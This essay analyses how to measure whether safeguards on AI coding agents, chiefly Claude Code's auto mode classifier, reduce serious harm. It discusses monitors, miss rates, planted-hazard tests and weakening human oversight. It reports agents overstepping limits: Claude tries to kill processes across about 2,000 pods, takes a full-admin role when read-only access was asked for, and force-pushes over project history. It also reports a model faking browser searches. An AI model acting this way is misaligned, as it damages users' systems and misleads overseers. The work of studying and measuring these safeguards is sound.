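A study with too few incidents usually finds no effect, which is weak evidence that there is none. When it does find an effect, the result is more misleading. Suppose a company compares 10 million sessions with the safeguard and 10 million without it, and the safeguard reduces the true rate of harm by 14%, from 2.8 to 2.4 incidents per million sessions. The company can expect 24 incidents with the safeguard and 28 without it.

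With 52 incidents in total, the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level is 18 against 34. That is a fall of 47%, more than three times the true fall of about 14%, so the company can't get a result that is both significant and roughly right. Its chance of getting a significant result is less than one in ten, and about one in fifteen significant results would wrongly indicate that the safeguard increased harm.

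The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described both errors in 2014 and called them type M, for magnitude, and type S, for sign. Both result from selection, because chance pushes some estimates up and others down, and only the extreme ones reach statistical significance. The same selection occurs when a vendor runs many small comparisons and announces the striking ones.

This exaggeration can hide risk compensation. The designers expected the safeguard to lower harm by 21%, from 2.8 to 2.2. A company that observes a fall of 47% will conclude that the safeguard worked better than designed and that users offset none of its benefit, when in fact they offset a third. Readers who see a large effect based on a few dozen incidents can check it by calculating the smallest effect that would have been significant in that study. If the reported effect is close to that minimum, its size mostly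 reflects the size of the study.

### What self-driving cars needed

Makers of self-driving cars faced the same problem a decade earlier, with miles instead of sessions. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they were safer than people. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. This figure again comes from the rule of three (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million).

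If the cars did have fatal crashes, but at a rate 20% below that of human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to give a test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the same test would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also observe that the safer the vehicles become, the harder it is to measure their safety, because there are fewer crashes to count.

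*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this kind of model, including similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for relying on a normal approximation that is inaccurate at low crash counts. That objection is fair when the method is used on a handful of deaths, but 11 billion miles at the lower rate would involve about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work reasonably well.

More importantly, 11 billion miles is optimistic, as Kalra and Paddock acknowledge, because they treat the human death rate as exactly known and test only for an improvement. With two fleets of equal mileage and a two-sided test, the events formula gives about 33 billion miles for each fleet. The baseline rate is harder to establish for AI agents than for cars, because there is no national record of how often people delete databases.

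Since then, one company has driven far enough to test part of the calculation. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in five areas, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury over that distance, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The table converts these rates into approximate counts. Its last column shows how far the cars would have to drive to detect a fall of only 14%, as in the running example, if the human rate were known exactly.

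| Crash outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected from human drivers over 271.3 million miles | Waymo's count | Miles to detect a 14% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 1,020 | 180 | 100 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 440 | 80 | 240 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 1.8 billion |
| Death (US rate, 2013) | 0.011 | 3 | not reported separately | 35 billion |

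There are now enough injury and airbag crashes to detect even a modest difference. There are enough crashes with a serious injury or death only because the difference is so large. Three against 58 is a far larger gap than chance would explain, but if Waymo's cars had been 14% safer than human drivers instead of 95%, the company would need more than six times its current mileage to detect the difference. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it doesn't report them as a separate category. Its mileage has almost reached the 275 million in the RAND report, but that figure assumes a fleet with no deaths.

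The same data also include a large percentage based on very few expected crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would still have none over that distance about 15% of the time.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises how earlier studies of Waymo's cars made finer comparisons as mileage grew. With 7.1 million miles, researchers could compare overall rates of injury crashes and police-reported crashes. With 56.7 million, they could divide crashes into eleven types, and they found that collisions between vehicles at intersections had fallen most. Waymo still combines all its software versions in most of its analyses, because splitting the miles would reduce statistical power. A vendor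 that updates its model during a study of a safeguard has the same choice. It can combine the versions and get a result that mixes their effects, or analyse each version separately and get noisier estimates.

When events are few, a study can miss even a large change. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combined a public database of incidents with 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California over four years. The average rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles implies about 40 incidents. The fitted trend implies that the rate fell by about half over the period, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is unsurprising, because by the events formula a comparison of two equal groups needs 74 incidents to detect a halving. The rate is also imprecise because some of the incidents happened outside California, while all the miles were driven there.

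Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) have pointed out that Waymo's results come from pre-mapped urban roads, so the results don't describe driving in general. They do show how fast evidence can accumulate. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March 2026, so its cars drove about 50 million more in the next three months. At that pace, they would need between seven and eight years to reach the 1.8 billion miles needed to detect a 14% fall in serious-injury crashes, and more than 170 years to reach the 35 billion for deaths.

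## How can analysts learn more from few incidents?

A vendor that can't wait for several hundred serious incidents can also count milder events, search its records more thoroughly, create hazards on purpose, or extrapolate from smaller tests. Each method reduces the data needed by adding an assumption about how its measurements relate to serious harm.

### Counting less severe events

The simplest way to have more incidents to analyze is to include less severe ones. Medical researchers call the combined measure a composite outcome. A heart trial, for example, may count deaths, heart attacks and operations to reopen an artery as one outcome. Dayan, Grant and colleagues (2024) write in *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* that the main benefit is a higher number of events, so a trial needs fewer participants.

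Counting milder losses can greatly reduce the number of sessions needed. Suppose that a million sessions produce 2.8 serious irreversible incidents and 100 milder losses, such as deleted files that the user can restore within an hour. If a safeguard lowers both rates by 14%, the vendor still needs about 1,330 events to detect the fall, but it can collect them from 7 million sessions per group instead of 256 million.

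This works only if the safeguard changes mild and serious harm by the same ratio. The rate ratio of the composite is an average of the two separate rate ratios, weighted by how common each kind of event was beforehand:

R(composite) = w × R(serious) + (1 − w) × R(mild)

Here w is the serious share of all events before the safeguard, 2.8 ÷ 102.8, or 2.7%. Suppose the safeguard is an undo button for local files. It halves the milder losses and does nothing for production databases, but users feel safer and auto-approve twice as often, so serious incidents rise from 2.8 to 3.6 per million. The composite falls from 102.8 to 53.6, so the vendor would report a 48% reduction in harm even though serious incidents, the harm it cares about most, rose 29%.

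A composite can also hide a benefit. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's auto mode doesn't send file edits inside the project directory to its classifier, because users can review those edits through version control. If auto mode prevented many serious deletions but no overwrites of project files, a composite made up mostly of such overwrites would barely change.

Heart trials tend to have the first problem. A 2022 review of 63 trials, *Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint*, found that operations to reopen an artery, the least important component, had the highest event rate and the largest treatment effect. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* gives the example of DREAM, a trial of the drug rosiglitazone in which the composite included death and new cases of diabetes, and most of the reduction came from diabetes.

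According to *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, composite outcomes are easiest to interpret when their components are similar in importance, frequency and response to treatment. For AI agents, requiring similar frequency removes most of the gain from using a composite, because adding a milder kind of incident that is as common as the serious kind only doubles the count. Lowering the severity cut-off slightly is therefore safer than lowering it a lot, and a vendor that uses a composite should publish the count for each component.

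### Near misses

A near miss is a dangerous action that an agent attempted but that a user or a safeguard stopped or reversed before it did serious harm. Anthropic describes three near misses from its own use of auto mode. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (units of software running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

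Blocked actions are far more common than serious incidents. At Gusto, a payroll software company, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. That is 100,000 sessions per million, about 36,000 times the rate of serious incidents in the running example. But many blocked actions aren't near misses. In Anthropic's March 2026 test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one being blocked, so false alarms alone could explain Gusto's figure.

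Even a perfect count of near misses would be hard to interpret after the launch of a safeguard. Suppose agents attempt a dangerous action a times per million sessions, and that someone or something stops a share c of these attempts. Then:

near misses = a × c

serious incidents = a × (1 − c)

| Situation | a | c | Near misses per million | Serious incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 10 | 72% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
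| Safeguard, same behaviour | 10 | 78% | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Safeguard, users hand over riskier work | 12.7 | 78% | 9.9 | 2.8 |

Near misses rise when the safeguard works, and they also rise when users cancel its whole benefit by giving the agent riskier work.

The safeguard changes the records too. A user who declines a prompt may have noticed a danger or changed their mind, and the log looks the same either way. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as one that lets every Python command run unchecked, so the classifier examines commands that nobody reviewed before. One bad plan can also produce several denials, because Claude looks for another route after each one. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session.

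A vendor can avoid most of these recording problems by running the same checker silently in both groups, logging its verdict on every action the agent attempts, and counting each session at most once. Apart from the checker's errors, this measures a instead of a × c, so the vendor must estimate c in some other way.

### Automated screening and human review

Some unreported incidents are visible in the logs. People can't read 10 million sessions, but a model can flag suspicious ones for them to check. The quality of this screen depends on its sensitivity, the share of harmful sessions it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless sessions it doesn't flag.

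Suppose that serious harm occurs in 1 session per 100,000, and that the screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Out of 10 million sessions:

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,990,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions contain serious harm, even though the screen flags only one harmless session in a thousand. At ten minutes per session, reviewers need about 1,700 hours, most of one person's working year, to find the 90 incidents.

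The vendor still needs the review because the number of flags would barely change even if a safeguard halved the harm. It would fall from about 10,090 to about 10,045, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 100.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, the count will include 100 false incidents along with the 90 real ones. A second, independent review of all 190 confirmed cases would remove most of these errors with little extra work.

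A second automated stage can reduce the number of sessions reviewers have to read. Anthropic's auto mode classifier has two stages, although it is meant to block actions, not count them. A fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower stage, which reasons about whatever the filter flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed dangerous actions to 17%. If a second stage changed the flags in the example by the same proportions, reviewers would read about 550 sessions instead of 10,090 and find 80 incidents instead of 90.

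Reviewers who read only flagged sessions can't tell whether the screen missed 10 incidents or 1,000. This matters most if the safeguard changes the screen's sensitivity. That could happen if the screen relied partly on users' reports, which are probably rarer in auto-approved sessions. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 45% in the group with the safeguard, the number of confirmed incidents would halve even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

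Reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of unflagged sessions. This is the only check that doesn't depend on the screen, but it is weak. In the example, one unflagged session in a million is harmful, so a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. By the rule of three, finding none would only put an upper bound of about 3,000 on the number of missed incidents. Lowering the bound to 100 would take 300,000 reviews.

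Analysts can sample more efficiently by reviewing more of the sessions that the screen nearly flagged, as long as they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If 100,000 sessions scored just below the threshold, reviewing 3,000 of them and finding no incidents would limit the number missed in that group to about 100. Some of the sample should still come from sessions with low scores, because a screen gives low scores to the kinds of harm it fails to detect. The Anthropic monitor that classified a real environment as simulated would have made that kind of error.

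### Planted hazards

Researchers can plant dangerous actions in sessions, rather than wait for agents to attempt them, and record whether anyone stops them. This measures c directly. If real agents made 10 dangerous attempts per million sessions, researchers would need about 105 million sessions to collect 1,053 attempts, but only 1,053 sessions if they planted one in each.

Anthropic published a study of this size in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with what auto mode did with the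 same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers allowed, while the testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed, a difference far too large to be due to chance. As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. Adding a human reviewer would have helped very little, since the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

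Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. People may stop reading as the session goes on, but testers who approve prompts quickly may also get through more of them, which would leave more careless people in the late group. A study could separate the two explanations by giving every tester the same number of prompts and varying only when the dangerous one appears.

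It is hard to know how well the 13.6% describes real work. The testers had nothing to lose, whereas a developer who sees a command aimed at their own production database has a reason to read it and knows what the database is for. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Real users may also see thousands of harmless prompts before a dangerous one, which would probably make them less alert. The comparison between people and auto mode probably carries over to real work better than either percentage, because both judged the same commands, but it applies to reviewers about as attentive as the testers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

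The study also doesn't measure risk compensation, because it didn't compare testers who knew about a safeguard with testers who didn't. Researchers could fix this by telling a random half of the testers that an automated check is also screening the commands. If that lowered their detection rate from 13.6% to 6.8%, about 310 testers per group would give 80% power to detect the change. This is probably the cheapest direct test of whether a safeguard makes people less careful, though it would measure attention, not lost data.

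### Why real test cases are scarce

The 11% miss rate was measured on one set of planted commands, and other test sets give very different results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks for Anthropic, and the miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

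| Test set | Cases | Share missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after changes | not reported | 7% |
| Planted commands, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions, March 2026 | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues | 253 state-changing actions | 81% |

The tests used different versions of the classifier, but the choice of cases probably explains most of the spread in their results. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the real actions, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and Claude would force-push, which overwrites the project's history. Planted commands that are obviously dangerous don't test whether the classifier can judge consent,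 which is almost all that ambiguous requests test.

The 52 real actions are the most relevant cases but also the fewest, because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in an employee's real session and someone to notice and label it. With so few cases, auto mode's 17% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%, so it might let through anywhere from 90 to 300 of every 1,000 dangerous attempts. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either way would take about 600 cases.

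The interval also doesn't account for two biases that would make the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic collected only actions that an employee had denied or that someone flagged afterwards, so the set excludes any that nobody noticed. And it used the same 52 actions to tune the classifier's first stage and to choose between designs.

### Extrapolating from many samples

A test of 1,000 requests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts such failures from how close the model comes to failing on the requests in the test. It measures each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 would usually pass an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is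 0.1%.

They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ, extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Analysts can forecast the worst of n requests by extending the line to S = 1/n. Suppose the line gives a probability of 0.1% for the one-in-100 request and 1% for the one-in-1,000 request. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and each further tenfold increase in requests reduces it by a third of its current value. The forecast is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 13% for the worst of 100,000.

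Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst probability, compared with 72% across all their test sizes. They never forecast across more than three orders of magnitude, and they drew the test requests and the simulated deployment from the same source. They also studied misaligned actions such as seeking power, but they used multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the tasks of an agent with access to a shell.

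The method did worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real chatbot prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246 at each model's worst deployment size. They were based on only 44 prompts, whereas Jones and colleagues used at least 100. Using more prompts did not reliably fix the error on a similar score for one small model, where the average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts and too high from 5,000 or 25,000.

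Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast needs a tail that stays straight and a test set that includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. Risk compensation could make the second condition fail. If a safeguard encourages users to give the agent database migrations they used to do themselves, sessions from before the safeguard launched will contain few examples of the work that now carries the most risk.

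Other methods estimate rare probabilities without extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference between the two versions. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event in steps. A probability of 1 in 1,000, for instance, is the product of three probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which takes few samples to estimate. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models give extremely long answers. However, their prompts are artificial, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

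OpenAI has used real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had a new model write the next response, and graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They also note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

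Coding sessions are harder to replay than chats because the result of a command depends on files and servers outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results, giving it a copy of the code and read-only access to network services. When a GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated run side by side, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. A vendor could therefore replay dangerous sessions without damaging anything. However, this would only count dangerous attempts, and the vendor would still have to work out how many would have caused serious harm.

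A vendor could replay old sessions with the safeguard switched on, starting with those in which the agent had credentials for a production system. Because replay keeps the user's behaviour fixed, it can be used to estimate the harm rate with the safeguard and unchanged behaviour (2.2 per million in the example), which is needed to calculate the offset. For the same reason, it can't show whether people supervise the agent less.

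## Which user behaviours are measured instead, and what do they show?

An agent does serious irreversible harm when it attempts something dangerous, nobody stops it, and the action reaches something valuable. Companies and researchers measure user behaviour related to each of these conditions. Exposure is how much the agent does without asking, and its main measure is the auto-approve rate. Attention is how closely users look at what the agent proposes or is doing. Possible damage depends on what the agent can reach, such as credentials and production systems.

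In the mixture formula, q is exposure. Attention mainly affects rM, the harm rate in manually approved sessions, while what the agent can reach affects both rM and rA. A vendor that tracks only q will therefore miss users who stop reading prompts or who give the agent the password to a live database.

Anthropic has published figures on all three for Claude Code. In the table, a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops working. Bypass mode turns off all permission prompts, while an allow-rule turns them off only for a chosen kind of command.

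| Step | Measure | Figure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Full auto-approval, new users | about 20% | Sessions of users with fewer than 50 sessions |
| Exposure | Full auto-approval, experienced users | over 40% | Sessions of users who have reached 750 |
| Exposure | Starts in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |
| Attention | Prompts approved | 93% (March 2026), 97% (August 2026) | Permission prompts shown |
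| Attention | Interruptions | 5% (new users), about 9% (experienced) | Turns |
| Attention | Plans rejected | 39% | Plans presented for approval |
| Possible damage | Manual allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% includes anyone who has done either even once. It would stay the same if every user went back to manual approval, so it can't show whether supervision has tightened.

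### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured auto-approval and interruptions among Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with 750 sessions used auto-approval about twice as often as new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but it rose by only four percentage points.

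Experienced users could be interrupting more partly because they auto-approve more often. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by declining a prompt, while a user who auto-approves has to interrupt. But if sessions of both kinds have the same number of turns, this would explain the whole rise in interruptions only if users interrupted about 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of manually approved ones. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within the same mode.

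Experienced users' higher rate of interruptions per turn doesn't show that they are watching for danger. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), about 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. The rate per turn also depends on how long turns last. If their turns lasted twice as long as new users' turns, experienced users would interrupt slightly less often than new users per hour of the agent's work.

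The comparison by experience also mixes changes in each person's behaviour with differences between people. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before publication, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from users finding a setting they already wanted.

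Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length (the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Running time is a rough measure of exposure, since a faster model finishes the same unsupervised work in fewer minutes.

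### Approvals, plans and time on the prompt

Between March and August 2026, the share of approval prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Such a low rate is consistent with users not reading the prompts, but doesn't prove that they aren't. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Refusals would also become rarer if newer models proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic published the corresponding approval rates, 93% and 97%, in separate articles and does not explain the change.

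Users reject plans far more often than they refuse individual actions, which suggests that they read the plans. However, a user may reject a plan because they want a different design. The 39% rejection rate is therefore evidence that people engage with the agent's work, but only weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous step.

Logs also miss much of developers' supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) sorts this supervision into four forms: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the results afterwards. Logs partly capture the first three, through allow-rules, plan rejections and interruptions respectively. But review often happens in another program, so a developer who auto-approves everything and then reads every changed line looks careless in the agent's telemetry. This would be a serious gap for most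 kinds of harm, but it matters less for irreversible harm, because reading the changes afterwards doesn't restore a deleted database.

Time spent on a prompt is another possible measure of attention. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four versions of an approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which violated the user's instructions. Three of the versions show how time and accuracy were related:

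| Prompt | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Instructions and full log in time order | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

People who saw more information took longer and made fewer dangerous mistakes. The group that saw the log took longest but was not the most accurate, although the difference in unsafe approvals between the two longer prompts could be due to chance. A vendor that judged prompts by reading time alone would have preferred the log. Reading time could also fall after a new safeguard because people are less careful or because the prompt is easier to understand.

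Closer observation doesn't remove the ambiguity. In its main experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* recorded the gaze, heart signals and clicks of 36 people who worked on Python tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily identified the fault when the agent's code failed visibly, but when the defect was silent, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. Many of them had run checks that would have appeared as supervision in an activity log but were too generic to reveal the defect.

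### What the agent could damage

An allow-rule widens what the agent can do unchecked, even if the agent never does it. Among active command-line users, 49.5% have written one for Bash, the shell through which Claude Code runs commands, and almost all of them have written a very broad one. Of all active command-line users, 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow every command of an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, since a Python script can delete files as easily as a shell command. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

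These rules make q and the approval rate harder to interpret. A session can count as manually approved even though the agent can run any Python code without asking, and the approval rate leaves out those commands because no prompt appears. In the running example, q is 0.2. If a quarter of the remaining sessions ran under such rules, the agent would be working largely unchecked in 40% of sessions.

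There is much less data on credentials and production access. For its February study, Anthropic had Claude score tool calls on its public API from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Deploying fixes to production web applications, for example, averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Few calls scored high on both, and Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest were tests. The scores are based on what an agent did with its access, so they don't measure what else it could have reached. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 38% worked on production systems and 49% with sensitive data, but only 53% said they restrict what their agents can access.

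### What developers say they do

Researchers can use surveys to measure supervision that logs don't record. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% often approve at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance, so careful code review is a poor guide to whether someone will catch a dangerous command. The seven types also differ in importance, and 36% of respondents often approve access to the internet or connected tools without close review, while only 21% do so for reading secrets and other sensitive files.

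Developers who knew of problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions this way, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents. This adjustment matters because people who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

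For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked about permission prompts in 18 interviews and a survey in which 107 practitioners answered the permission questions. About 48% said that they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The survey also contains the closest thing to self-reported risk compensation. About 55% of respondents said they are more likely to grant a permission when safeguards constrain risky actions, and 82% said so for when the agent works in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said they pay less attention to requests in such an environment. The theory predicts this behaviour, and it may be sensible, since a careless approval inside a sandbox does little damage if the sandbox works. But the answers don't show how much people reduce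 their supervision, or whether they reduce it by more than the safeguard justifies.

Neither survey used a random sample, and people are poor judges of their own attention. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied whether users notice when an agent deceives them. About 76% said they check the AI's work, but only 8.6% noticed the risk in the basic test. So the share of people who read prompts carefully is probably well below 48%.

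### Why growing trust looks the same

In the running example, q doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 after the company adds a safeguard. Anthropic's February study found about the same doubling between new and experienced users of a single product. If a vendor launched a safeguard and followed new users until they reached 750 sessions, it might therefore see q double even if the safeguard had changed nobody's behaviour.

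Several processes that don't involve a safeguard could produce such a rise. Users may have come to trust the agent more. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users may also have moved on to harder work, which people supervise less. On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. Or users may have become tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automated systems itself weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires.

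Growth in the number of users can also hide risk compensation. Suppose new users auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%, and each group runs half of all sessions, so the overall share, q, is 30%. If new users' share of sessions rises to 80%, q falls to 24% without anyone becoming more careful. Comparing users with the same amount of experience before and after a launch would remove this error, but not the effect of a better model released in the same month.

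Comparisons between users don't show whether safeguards lead people to take more risk either. Wu and colleagues tested 110 pairings of a development activity with a safeguard and found no significant link between how much autonomy developers give their agents and which safeguards they use. If safeguards led developers to give agents more autonomy, one would expect a link. However, cautious developers may both use more safeguards and give less autonomy, which would hide any such effect.

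### Experiments that vary the safeguard

An experiment can separate these explanations by giving a safeguard to some users at random and recording how all users supervise the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to this design. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, while the other 7, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

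One group approved or denied each of 18 actions. For a second group, a model screened the actions first, allowing 8 automatically and passing on the other 10, including all 7 that overreached. Both groups therefore made decisions about the same 7 overreaching actions. People without the screening approved 40.3% of them, and people with it approved 46.1%. The approval rate was higher with screening for six of the seven.

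This is the direction risk compensation predicts, but the evidence is weak. If every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +14 percentage points. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so the real interval is probably wider. With an intracluster correlation of 0.3, detecting a true difference of this size with 80% power would take about 460 people per group, while Yan's groups had 34 and 44. The screening also changed the mix of prompts. Seven of the second group's ten prompts were for overreaching actions, compared with seven of the first group's eighteen. People who expect to approve most requests might approve more bad ones when most of the requests are bad.

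A third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. These participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. The 67% leaves out actions that a "never" rule blocked, so it overstates how lenient the group was. When all 7 actions are counted for every participant, 60% went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action by hand.

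The larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained when Yan excluded participants recruited later for this group alone. People who had set rules may have felt protected and relaxed, but they also made some decisions earlier and saw fewer prompts. Yan designed the study to compare whole permission systems, not to isolate the effect of one feature. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so their answers give no sign that the rules made anyone feel safer. No participant had money or data at stake.

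Other experiments vary what people see rather than how well they are protected. Hossain and colleagues found that approval prompts made people more careful, which shows that a safeguard can increase attention when it works by informing the user. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 frequent chatbot users spent two weeks with chatbots that had added warnings about risky responses. Nearly all reported greater awareness of possible harms, but the changes in their trust and behaviour were more mixed. Unlike agents, chatbots also don't act on a user's files.

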